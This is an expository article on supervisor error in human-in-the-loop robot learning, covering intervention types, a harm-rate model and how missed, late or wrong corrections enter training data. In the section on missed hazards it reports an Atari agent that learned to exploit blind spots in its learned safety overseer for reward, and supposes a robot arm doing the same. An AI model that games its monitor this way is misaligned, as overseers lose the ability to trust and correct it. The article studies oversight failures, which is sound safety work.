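# Supervisor error in human-in-the-loop robot learning and its safety risks

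## How robots learn under human supervision, and how a supervisor can err

Human-in-the-loop robot learning is a group of methods in which a robot improves at a task while a human supervisor watches and intervenes when it goes wrong. The interventions become training data. They should also keep people safe, because a robot that is still learning makes mistakes that a finished product should not. This protection works only if the supervisor notices a mistake in time and responds appropriately.

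In an invented example, a woman with weak hands has a robot arm beside her chair that is still learning to pass her cups and help her into a cardigan. A supervisor watches through two cameras from an office some miles away, as companies already do with some home robots, and can halt the arm or take over with a hand controller. The woman is the user, the person the robot serves or touches. She faces most of the danger, because the cup may hold hot tea and her forearm is inside the sleeve while the robot pulls. Her grandson, who sometimes wanders up to the chair, is a bystander. The supervisor is at no physical risk but cannot feel how tight the sleeve has become. A care worker supervising from inside the room would see more, but the arm could hit them too.

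*Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports 252 trials in which a commercial robot arm used a learned policy to dress seated participants, some of whom moved about or used a phone meanwhile. The average success rate for dressing was 89%, but this figure doesn't cover injuries. Passing someone food or drink also involves subtle rules. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out that people pass a bowl of hot soup differently from a glass of water, and that the receiver may read a slow movement as a warning to take care. Such rules are hard to write by hand, which is much of the reason for having robots learn them.

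### Why a learning robot has to act before it is competent

A policy is the rule a robot learns for choosing its next action from what it senses. The home arm's policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a movement. The rule is shaped by training instead of written by hand, and there are two main ways to train.

In imitation learning, the supervisor first drives the arm through the task several times. Training then adjusts the policy until it does roughly what the person did in the recorded situations. If the cuff later slips two centimetres and no demonstration shows a slipped cuff, the policy's next action is worse, which takes the arm even further from the recorded situations. Roboticists call these compounding errors. Adding more perfect demonstrations does little to reduce them, because a person who does the task well rarely reaches the states that the robot's own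 mistakes lead to. Someone has to let the robot act and make mistakes, then demonstrate how to recover.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a numerical reward instead of examples. It tries actions, and training makes those that led to a higher total reward more likely. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical reward for a robot that folds laundry and makes espresso. The robot loses one point at every time step until it succeeds, and receives a large penalty if it fails. It therefore learns to complete the task quickly. Such a formula would not penalize the robot for frightening or bruising someone along the way unless a person marked the whole attempt as a failure.

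Eder and colleagues pointed out early that a reinforcement learner has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones to tell them apart, so people need protection during teaching as well as afterwards. Practice in simulation reduces people's exposure to undesirable actions but does not eliminate it, at least for dexterous hands. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) argues that a new hand or task still needs adaptation on the real machine. The paper adopts a common compromise in which the policy explores and a person takes over before a failure becomes unrecoverable.

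### One cycle of human-gated learning

In human-gated learning, the person decides when to take control from the robot and when to give it back. The name comes from *HG-DAgger* (2018), which treats the supervisor as a gate between human and learner control. The scheme is still in use, though most of the techniques around it have been replaced. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach a pair of robot arms to fold and hang towels, insert screwdriver bits and pack chains into boxes. None of those tasks involves touching a person, but the home arm could learn by the same steps.

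The arm acts first, starting from a policy trained on the supervisor's demonstrations. It plans its movements in short chunks (50 steps each in this system) and computes the next chunk while executing the current one.

A purely human-gated system has no alarm, so the supervisor has to watch the arm the whole time it runs and compare what it is doing with what it should be doing.

When something looks wrong, the supervisor takes over. In Gu and colleagues' system, the supervisor uses a virtual-reality controller to move the arms by small amounts from their current position, and the software discards any queued actions so that the old plan cannot resume by itself. Once the problem is fixed, the supervisor hands back control and the policy continues from the new position without restarting the task. The supervisor must also judge when to hand back control, because doing so while the cuff is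 still crooked leaves the arm in the state where it failed.

The system logs every action and whether it came from the human or the policy, but not whether the action was good. At the end, the supervisor confirms whether the task succeeded, and only confirmed successes enter the training set. Even this check depends on what the supervisor can see, and a remote supervisor may have only a camera. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) shows a camera view that hides whether a plug has gone fully into its socket, which a person on the spot can judge accurately.

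Gu and colleagues' software then retrains the policy, producing a new version after every five accepted attempts. The robot loads each new version between attempts, and a whole session takes less than an hour. Such fast updates can create a safety risk, because the supervisor may be judging what the arm can be trusted to do from a version it stopped using ten minutes ago.

### Other ways to supervise

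In robot-gated learning, the robot rather than the supervisor decides when help is needed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one such method, ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when the situation looks new, as measured by disagreement among several copies of the policy, or when the estimated chance of completing the task has dropped. This reduces how much the human has to watch, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) presents its own version as a way to spare the human's attention. However, if the policy is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty, the robot doesn't ask for help. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) chose human gating for a similar reason, because they wanted a deployed robot to be trustworthy and to succeed at its tasks.

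Supervision can also take forms that involve no driving at all.

| Form | Who starts it | Effect on the movement | What the robot can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated takeover | Supervisor | Supervisor drives | A better action |
| Robot-gated request | Robot | Supervisor drives once the robot asks | A better action, where the robot had doubts |
| Veto | Supervisor, before the movement starts | The planned movement does not happen | That this plan was unacceptable |
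| Emergency stop | Supervisor, or anyone near the button | The robot halts | At most, that something failed |
| Physical correction | User or on-site supervisor, by pushing | The robot gives way or changes course | Which way the person wanted it to go |
| Rating afterwards | Supervisor | None | How good the attempt was |

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) sorts such signals by what they convey. A correction indicates what to do instead, while an evaluation only grades what the robot has already done. Timing matters as much as content for safety, because a bad grade given in the evening cannot prevent a scald the arm caused that morning.

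These categories blur in real systems. In Liu, Mai and colleagues' set-up, the software scales down the supervisor's input and adds it to the base policy's action, so the supervisor nudges the arm but never fully controls it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and uses a second learned program to time interventions, correct the robot and return control, with the human as a last backstop. The human would mostly face cases the program had missed.

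### Two jobs in one pair of hands

A supervisor protects the people near the robot in the moment and teaches the robot how to act later. Liu, Mai and colleagues give both jobs to the same person, who steers the arm out of trouble, labels each attempt a success or a failure, and forces a reset if the robot enters a dangerous state. A good intervention often does not serve both purposes.

If the home arm swings a full cup towards the user's face and the supervisor hits the stop in time, nobody gets burned. But under Gu and colleagues' rules, the software discards every stopped attempt, so the robot learns nothing from it and may well swing the cup the same way again. Liu, Mai and colleagues record a forced reset as a failure, which at least gives the learner a signal that something went wrong. Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also titled *Physical AI*, recommends that engineers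 log a human emergency stop separately from an equipment fault or an automatic safety cut-out, because each means something different in training.

A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from a rescue. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path until the supervisor takes control just short of a tree. The resulting data show how to avoid trees but may not show how to stay on the path. If the home arm's supervisor always catches the cup as it begins to tip, the arm collects many examples of saving a tipping cup and few of holding one level.

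A supervisor can also intervene too late. Waiting to see whether the arm will free a snagged sleeve by itself can make sense for teaching, and the eventual demonstration may be excellent, but the delay hurts the user, whose thumb is caught in the snag. In their simulation experiments, Zhu and colleagues saw some supervisors notice a slow mistake and wait in case the robot recovered.

Training software tends to treat a supervisor's corrections as right even when they are doubtful. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as a good action, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. But they also acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. Their method can tolerate some bad corrections because it also learns from the robot's own attempts and uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, but it cannot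 detect when a particular correction hurt somebody.

### Four errors

A hazard is a situation in which the robot's next actions would injure someone unless changed. A supervisor can err in four ways.

In a **missed intervention**, the supervisor does nothing when the robot needs correcting. For example, the sleeve catches on the user's thumb and the arm keeps pulling. The supervisor may have been reading a message, the cardigan may have hidden the thumb from both cameras, or the supervisor's attention may have faded, as it tends to over a long watch. The supervisor may also have been looking at another robot, since one person is expected to monitor several, according to the Shanghai monograph. If the cardigan eventually goes on and the supervisor confirms a success, the painful pull can enter the training set as an ordinary part of a good attempt.

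**Delayed intervention.** The supervisor acts, but after the error has grown, whether or not there is still time to prevent harm. Zhu and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $c(s_i, a_i)$ be the cost that the supervisor attaches to action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The supervisor takes over at time $t$ when

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $w$ is how many steps the supervisor looks back, and $\alpha$ is how much accumulated error the supervisor tolerates before taking over. A distracted supervisor has a higher $\alpha$ than an attentive one. Suppose the arm drags the sleeve off line, each bad step adds 1 to the error, and the supervisor looks back 30 steps. The supervisor takes over at the fourth bad step if $\alpha = 3$ and at the twenty-first if $\alpha = 20$. If each bad step adds only 0.5, the current step and the 30 before it never total more than 15.5, so the distracted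 supervisor never takes over, rather than taking over late. A single large error, by contrast, can exceed the threshold at once.

The formula is a simplification, because real attention wanders within a session and does not stay at a fixed threshold. The behaviour it models does occur, however. Zhu and colleagues' human supervisors sometimes failed to react in time without being told to be slow, and in some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash. Some delay also comes from how the robot moves. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) notes that a robot that moves in chunks may have carried out part of a bad movement before a supervisor can see where it leads, and addresses this by showing the supervisor the planned motion in a headset beforehand.

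In a **wrong intervention**, the supervisor responds badly to a real problem. For example, the supervisor sees the snag and pulls the arm straight back, which tightens the sleeve around the thumb. The controls can be at fault as well as the supervisor's judgement. *ROVE* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot hand jump abruptly. *ROVE*, which concerns humanoid robots that people steer remotely, assumes from the outset that human interventions are a mixture of good and bad, which is more cautious than what Amin and colleagues assume.

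An **unnecessary intervention** occurs when the supervisor steps in although the arm is working well. This is an easy mistake to make because competent behaviour can look odd. The policy in *Dressing in Motion* tilts its gripper backwards when a person raises a shoulder, and a supervisor who expected a fixed path might take that for a fault. Stepping in interrupts the user and may jolt them. It can also harm training. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues mark the robot's actions just before any intervention as low quality because they assume the human saw a failure coming, so an unnecessary intervention would cause sound behaviour to be marked as low quality.

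The same kind of error can produce a harmful intervention or a harmless one. An intervention is harmful if it causes injury itself or turns a safe state into a dangerous one. Pulling the sleeve tight is harmful, but nudging the arm uselessly to the left is only wrong. An unnecessary stop does little damage when the gripper is empty, but it can do a lot when the arm freezes with a hot cup tilted over the user's lap.

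All four are errors by a supervisor who means well. Deliberately driving the arm into the user is a different problem. Baraka and colleagues separate dangerous teaching by mistake from dangerous teaching by bad actors because the remedies differ. If the robot warns an honest supervisor that a correction looks unsafe, it may get a better correction next time. A warning is useless against a malicious supervisor, so the robot needs a limit that no instruction can override. Carelessness still counts as error, because a supervisor who fails to watch the arm does not intend the resulting injury.

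## The formal argument: when supervision reduces harm and when it adds to it

A supervisor who means well can still miss a hazard, act too late or make things worse. Whether people end up safer overall depends on how often each of these happens, and on what the robot would have done with nobody watching. The argument against relying on supervision runs as follows:

1. A learning robot sometimes creates hazards.
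2. The people who run it make one person responsible for stopping them.
3. That person errs at some rate.
4. The rate depends partly on how the robot behaves.
5. So supervision cannot guarantee safety, and it can add harm.

The conclusion contains two claims, that supervision cannot guarantee safety and that it adds harm, and the second needs more support. The first holds if the robot creates hazards and the supervisor sometimes fails to stop them. But a supervisor who merely fails to help leaves the user no worse off than with no supervisor, so the second also requires showing that some interventions injure people, or that the robot runs in a riskier way because someone is watching it.

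### How well the premises hold

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) gives the fullest version of this argument, for cars. It treats a test vehicle and its safety driver as one system, whose failure rate includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the driver fails to rescue it. It asks developers to show that the driver is alert, responds in time and handles the failure adequately, and that the vehicle fails in ways a person can supervise. The driver's performance therefore depends partly on how the vehicle fails. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* (Koopman) applies similar reasoning to AI-driven machines in general, and warns that a company can put a person in a position where a mistake is inevitable.

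For robots that learn next to people, Eder and colleagues come closest to addressing this question, though they don't ask whether the operator's interventions could increase harm. They point out that the draft international technical specification for collaborative robots at the time required experts to assess the risks of each finished task before anyone used the robot. A robot that learns new tasks on the job has no finished task to assess. Its operator defines the task and trains the robot, often within reach of the arm, so the person most exposed to the risks does much of the work of keeping the task safe.

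Good evidence supports the premise that learning creates hazards. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied software agents that learned Atari games while a human blocked actions the researchers had declared catastrophic. Such agents have to attempt bad actions in order to learn. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game kept attempting catastrophic moves at a low rate, and it stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both further learning and the randomness in its choices. A robot that starts from human demonstrations should begin much more safely than these agents did, though compounding errors can still lead it into unsafe actions.

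Methods for safe robot learning often neglect supervisor error, as Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues observe in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023). *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes field evidence of such errors from a comparison by Robinson and colleagues between human-robot search-and-rescue teams and fully autonomous ones. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or to cross difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unneeded or made things worse.

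The premise that errors depend on the robot's behaviour is the least settled, because the dependence can run in either direction. Koopman and Osyk hold that supervising gets harder as the automation matures. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) cites research indicating that drivers may pay less attention as their trust in the vehicle grows. In Pong, the supervisor's job changed greatly as the agent learned. At first the human saw one catastrophic attempt in every 166 observations and spent about 0.8 seconds on each observation, so an attempt came about every two minutes. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations, or one every 22 hours at the same pace.

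However, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people supervising a pick-and-place robot were more sensitive to possible failures by a highly competent robot than by an incompetent one when the robot moved in a way they expected or that made its goal clear. The study had 60 participants, with only ten in each condition, so this is modest evidence against assuming that people always supervise a more competent robot less well.

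### More harm than what?

"Adds harm" means nothing without a comparison, and there are at least three to choose from.

One baseline is the same robot doing the same task with nobody watching. If the sleeve catches the user's thumb while the supervisor is reading a message, the user is hurt exactly as she would have been with no supervisor, so the missed intervention adds no harm relative to this baseline. A harmful intervention does add harm, for instance when the supervisor halts an arm that was working well and tea spills onto the user's lap.

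Another baseline is a slower or more restricted robot, perhaps one that moves at a quarter of the speed, carries only lidded cups and never touches clothing. A missed intervention can add harm relative to this baseline if the restricted robot would never have pulled on the sleeve.

The last is no robot. People can still be hurt without one. A woman with weak hands can scald herself pouring her own tea, and a hurried care worker can wrench her arm. Showing that a supervised robot is safer than no robot requires figures for how often those injuries happen.

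Saunders and colleagues directly compared supervised and unsupervised agents. In the game Road Runner, the unsupervised agent averaged 0.005 deaths per frame, and blocking reduced this fiftyfold, to 0.0001. A human did the blocking for the first four and a half hours, and then a program trained to imitate the human took over. This is a strong result for supervision, but an unnecessary block in a video game only loses some points or slows learning, so the experiment didn't account for the injuries a robot can cause by halting unnecessarily beside a person.

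### A model of the harm rate

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for deciding whether a human or an automatic system should detect failures, based on the consequences of misses and false alarms and the prior probability of a failure. The model below applies the same kind of analysis to a supervised robot. It is an illustration, not a published result, and all its numbers are invented.

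Suppose the robot creates hazards at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour. The supervisor misses a hazard with probability $m$. If the supervisor does respond, the response comes too late to prevent harm with probability $l$, and a response in good time is the wrong one with probability $w$. The supervisor also makes $\mu$ unnecessary interventions an hour, and each causes harm with probability $q$. Expected harm per hour is then

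$$H = \lambda\,[\,1-(1-m)(1-l)(1-w)\,] + \mu q$$

Without a supervisor it is $\lambda$. This assumes that every hazard nobody averts causes exactly one harm, and that all harms are equally bad.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards per hour ($\lambda$) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a miss ($m$) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of being too late ($l$) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a wrong correction ($w$) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
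| Share of hazards averted | 77% | 43% |
| Harm from unnecessary interventions ($\mu q$) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Harms per hour, supervised** | **0.024** | **0.0016** |
| **Harms per hour, unsupervised** | **0.1** | **0.001** |

Early in training, the robot arm hurts someone about once in 42 hours with a supervisor and once in 10 hours without one. Late in training, it hurts someone about once in 640 hours with a supervisor and once in 1,000 hours without one. The arm is far safer late in training in both conditions, but by then the supervisor causes more harm than they prevent.

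The supervisor's inattention looks like the obvious cause, but it isn't the main one. Subtracting one rate from the other shows that supervision reduces harm exactly when

$$\lambda(1-m)(1-l)(1-w) > \mu q$$

The left side is the harm the supervisor averts, and the right side is the harm they cause. In the late case, a supervisor who caught every hazard in time and always chose the right response would avert 0.001 harms an hour and still cause 0.001, only breaking even. The reversal happens because the robot became a hundred times safer while the harm from unnecessary interventions stayed the same. Lapses of attention further lower the ratio of harm averted to harm caused.

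This harm may not stay the same as the robot learns. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) models a supervisor who judges danger from a mental picture of how the robot moves. Supervisors step in when the robot leaves the set of states they believe are safe, even if it is in no real danger. Training the robot does not by itself correct the supervisor's mental picture, so false alarms could continue at the same rate, or even increase if the robot learns unfamiliar movements. But the rate can also fall. In the paper's user study, robots that learned the supervisor's idea of safety and used it to govern their movements caused significantly fewer false alarms than robots with a standard safety controller. If $\mu q$ in the late case fell to 0.0001, supervised harm would be about 0.0007 an hour and the supervisor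 would be worth having again.

The reversal also depends on counting all harms equally. If the hazards are scalds and the unnecessary halts only spill cold water, the late supervisor may do much more good than the table shows. For example, if a scald counts as twenty times worse than a splash, the supervisor averts the equivalent of about 0.0086 splashes an hour and causes 0.001.

A wrong correction can also do more damage than the hazard would have done if left alone, although the model assumes it doesn't. For example, pulling the arm back on a snagged sleeve may injure a thumb that would otherwise only have been sore. If a wrong correction does $k$ times the damage of the hazard left alone, supervision stops helping once $wk$ reaches 1, even with no unnecessary interventions. If one correction in ten is wrong, this happens at $k = 10$.

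Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives a reason to expect $w$ to rise as a machine improves. Writing about industrial plants, she argued that manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months watching may take over clumsily and make the process oscillate. Operators also need more skill than usual at that moment, because something has already gone wrong. A learning robot's supervisor similarly gets less practice as the robot improves and corrections drop from, say, one every few minutes to two a month.

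A better robot can cause more harm than its predecessor if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose an early robot creates 0.1 hazards an hour and its supervisor fails on 5% of them. Ignoring unnecessary interventions, this causes 0.005 harms an hour. Its successor creates only 0.02 hazards an hour, but the supervisor now fails on half of them, so the harm doubles to 0.01 an hour. Removing the supervisor would double it again, to 0.02, so it is better to keep the supervisor and check whether supervision still works each time the robot improves.

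### Whether there is time to act

No amount of attention helps if the hazard is faster than the supervisor. Supervision can prevent an injury only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the moment the hazard becomes visible to the moment it injures someone. The stopping time belongs on the left because a moving arm takes time to brake. For a remote supervisor, delay in the video adds to the time needed to notice, and delay in the controls adds to the time needed to act.

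Suppose the cup is 40 centimetres from the user's face when the arm starts to swing it the wrong way, and that noticing, deciding, acting and stopping the arm take one second altogether. (This is a round figure for the example, not a measured reaction time.) If the arm moves at 0.25 metres a second, the cup travels no more than 25 centimetres and stops at least 15 centimetres from the user's face. At 1 metre a second, it reaches the user's face after 0.4 seconds, before the supervisor can stop it.

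If a hazard always causes harm before the supervisor can intervene, $l$ equals 1 in the model. The harm rate becomes $\lambda + \mu q$, so the supervisor prevents no harm, however attentive, and any harmful false alarms add to it.

Saunders and colleagues likewise say that their scheme needs an environment slow enough for a human to intervene, which rules out inherently fast tasks. They slowed the games down while the human was watching. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of an autonomous system's decisions to match what supervisors can handle. A slower home arm gives its supervisor more time, but it also takes longer to practise each task and leaves the user half-dressed for longer.

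A person at the controls can need longer to decide than they expect. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She argues that an operator who has to act quickly without that preparation acts on minimal information. A supervisor who looks up from another robot to find an arm halfway through a sleeve is in much the same position.

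Some hazards also can't be prevented at the last second. Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that a change of course can prevent just before they happen from those caused by a decisive error hundreds of frames earlier, and they tested only the easier type. For the home arm, a swinging cup is usually the easier type, but a cup that the arm gripped badly ten seconds ago may be the harder type, because stopping the arm won't stop the cup from slipping.

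Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds and without warning required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. For a supervised robot, this means also considering the option of using no robot, which designers can easily forget once they have hired someone to watch.

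### When a supervisor's presence permits a riskier robot

A company that would never let an unsupervised arm carry hot tea may allow it once someone is watching on a screen. Adding a supervisor then raises the hazard rate. Suppose that without a supervisor, the company would have run a restricted arm that carries only lidded, lukewarm cups and causes 0.01 harms an hour. With a supervisor, it runs the early-training arm listed in the table, which causes 0.024 harms an hour. The supervisor averts more than three-quarters of the hazards, but the user is still hurt more than twice as often as she would have been with the restricted arm. To match the restricted arm, the supervisor would have to fail on no more than 9% of hazards instead of 23%.

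Missed interventions can add harm when people let a robot do a dangerous task because they trust its supervisor to step in. For example, they may let a robot arm carry hot tea only because they believe the supervisor will notice if the cup swings, but a tired supervisor can miss it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes this argument in detail about software rather than robots. He examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used in courts, welfare offices and similar settings. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. Green says policymakers should improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without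 frequent human overrides. He also objects that oversight shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the relatively powerless staff who operate it. Koopman makes the same complaint about operators of physical machines.

Green's evidence on how badly people override algorithms is of little use for predicting how well supervisors stop robot arms. A judge reading a risk score has more time than a supervisor with an emergency stop, and is making a moral decision as well as a factual one. Green's point about permission applies better to robots, because it requires only that an institution treat oversight as effective without testing it.

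*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) applies similar reasoning to vehicles and presents it as an advantage. It estimates how many remote operators a region would need to supervise automated cars as they merge onto motorways, and concludes that human supervision may ease the deployment of imperfect vehicles in some safety-critical settings. Bainbridge noted decades earlier that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

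Permission of this kind is sometimes justified. A woman who can get dressed at seven instead of waiting for a carer at ten may reasonably accept some extra risk, and a count of harms leaves out that benefit. But she can only weigh the risk properly if someone has measured how often the supervisor fails.

### Does an imperfect supervisor still beat none?

Two imperfect safeguards can still be better than one. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for having a human and an AI system check for hazards together. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots an overlapping 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the researcher alone and 30% for the assistant alone. The benefit shrinks as their errors become more alike, and if the assistant misses everything the researcher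 misses, the pair still misses 20%.

That possibility matters for robots because a supervisor who trusts the machine tends to pay less attention just when it looks confident and is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people overseeing AI systems often trust them more than is warranted, and that human error can sometimes amplify risks. A supervisor who catches only a few hazards is still better than one who catches none, provided they cause no harm themselves. The calculation in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* counts only hazards that both parties miss, but a supervisor who can halt or drive a robot can also create new ones.

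So the reply is correct when the robot does the same task, in the same way and at the same speed, as it would with nobody watching, and the supervisor averts more harm than their interventions cause. If people use a riskier robot because a supervisor is present, supervision reduces harm only if the supervised robot causes less harm than the restricted robot they would otherwise have used.

Designers can do a lot to make the second condition hold. If the robot can freeze safely at any moment, an unnecessary stop does almost no harm, $q$ is close to zero, and even a drowsy supervisor with a stop button is very unlikely to make things worse. An arm holding a lidded cup of lukewarm tea is one example. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between processes that operators can simply shut down and those, like an aircraft in flight, that someone has to stabilize first. An arm helping the user out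 of her chair is closer to the aircraft, because she may fall if it stops halfway.

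## Training experiments: what late, missing and wrong interventions teach a robot

A model of the harm rate counts each supervisor error once, when it happens, but a learning robot can also repeat the error later. If the home arm's supervisor pulls a snagged sleeve straight back and the software stores the pull as a demonstration, the next version of the policy may do the same whenever a sleeve snags. By then another supervisor may be on duty, and if the company sends one policy to all its robots, the repeated error may affect a different person.

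Different supervisor errors teach the robot different things. The robot copies a wrong correction. When the supervisor misses an intervention, the bad movement is recorded without an objection, and many training methods treat that as approval. A late intervention teaches the robot the rescue but not how to avoid needing one, as with the vehicle that nearly hit a tree. These errors enter the training data even when nobody is hurt, as when the supervisor misses a snag that happens to spare the user's thumb.

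### What DAgger guarantees

Human-gated learning descends from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In DAgger, the current policy acts, and an expert then says what they would have done in every situation it reached. The method adds these answers to the data already collected, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a guarantee for this method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

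Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ does the task, and $J(\pi^*)$ the total when the expert does it. If a robot only copies recorded demonstrations, and picks a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square comes from compounding errors, because one early slip can put the robot in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. With DAgger, after enough rounds of training, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

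$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the rate of disagreement with the expert that training cannot remove, measured in situations the robot itself gets into. $u$ is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on, and $O(1)$ does not grow with the length of the task. For a task of 100 steps with 1% disagreement, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which is as bad as failing at every step, so the first bound is uninformative. For the same task and disagreement rate, $uT\epsilon_N$ is only 1 if $u$ is 1.

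Both bounds limit how far the robot's cost can exceed the expert's, so they measure closeness to the supervisor rather than safety. If the supervisor tightens the sleeve at every snag, a robot that copies this perfectly satisfies both bounds and hurts the user just as often. The bounds are also weak when the cost is an injury. An extra cost of 1 per attempt is tolerable if it stands for a dropped cardigan, but if it stands for a scald, the bounds permit one extra scald per attempt. Ross and colleagues add that in the worst case $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, which removes the advantage over plain imitation. They expect $u$ to stay small where the expert can quickly recover from the robot's mistakes, but nobody can undo a spill of hot tea.

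The guarantee covers the finished policy, but people near the robot are also exposed to the unfinished ones. *HG-DAgger* notes that DAgger gives a partly trained policy control during data collection and can cause supervisor errors. In some versions, a weighted coin toss decides at each time step whether the person's action or the robot's takes effect. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time feels a lag and may overcorrect. In the paper's simulated driving task, DAgger's learning became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more often, and the researchers suspected that this lag had made the human's labels worse. Human gating avoids the problem by giving the person uninterrupted control.

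Letting the supervisor decide when to take over also changes which situations get a label. In DAgger, the expert labels every situation the robot reaches, whereas HG-DAgger records the expert's actions only during takeovers. If the supervisor misses a hazard, it adds nothing to the data, so the robot gets no new training to avoid it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies DAgger's bound unchanged to human-gated versions, which seems to require a supervisor who takes over whenever the robot departs from what they would have done. *HG-DAgger* defines a safe state as one that the human judges to be safe, and excludes uses where the human cannot quickly identify and react to danger.

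A habitually late supervisor might also distort the robot's danger threshold. HG-DAgger trains several copies of the policy, logs how much they disagree at each takeover, and sets the threshold at the average of the last quarter of the log. If the supervisor waits until the robot is in serious trouble, when the copies presumably disagree more, the threshold will be too high. The paper proposes using this threshold to decide when a trained robot should hand over to a more cautious controller, so that handover would also come too late.

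### When a missed hazard counts as an example of safety

A missed hazard leaves a gap in the data under HG-DAgger, but it produces a false label under other methods. In an early Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a human blocked catastrophic actions for about four and a half hours while software recorded every proposed action as blocked or not blocked. An image classifier called the Blocker learned from these records and then replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Any catastrophic action that the human had missed entered the Blocker's training data as an example of a safe action.

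An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, so the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger there.

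The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained it. Average deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without supervision was 0.005, so the Blocker reduced deaths by about 60% before the corrections and about 98% after them. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and the paper does not report how many labels were wrong or distinguish lapses of attention from other mistakes. The supervisors were also two of the paper's authors, who had good reason to concentrate.

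A few bad labels could matter this much because the agent gained from finding them. Through trial and error it found situations that the Blocker misjudged, and training then made it return to them. A home arm rewarded for finishing quickly could do the same if its automatic overseer had learned from a person who never noticed snags hidden by the cardigan. The arm could learn to pull through hidden snags without intending to deceive anyone, because doing so would bring more reward than stopping.

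Some label errors take little effort to find. For Road Runner and Space Invaders, the researchers narrowed their search to frames where the Blocker's output differed from the human's label. This method misses errors that the Blocker has learned to reproduce.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much watching their scheme needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

The total human time is $C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$, where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time spent on each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ would have been about 100,000 and the total about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330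 eight-hour shifts. Learning from a safer robot therefore takes much more human time. In either case, a supervisor who missed one catastrophe in twenty would label about six of the 120 as safe.

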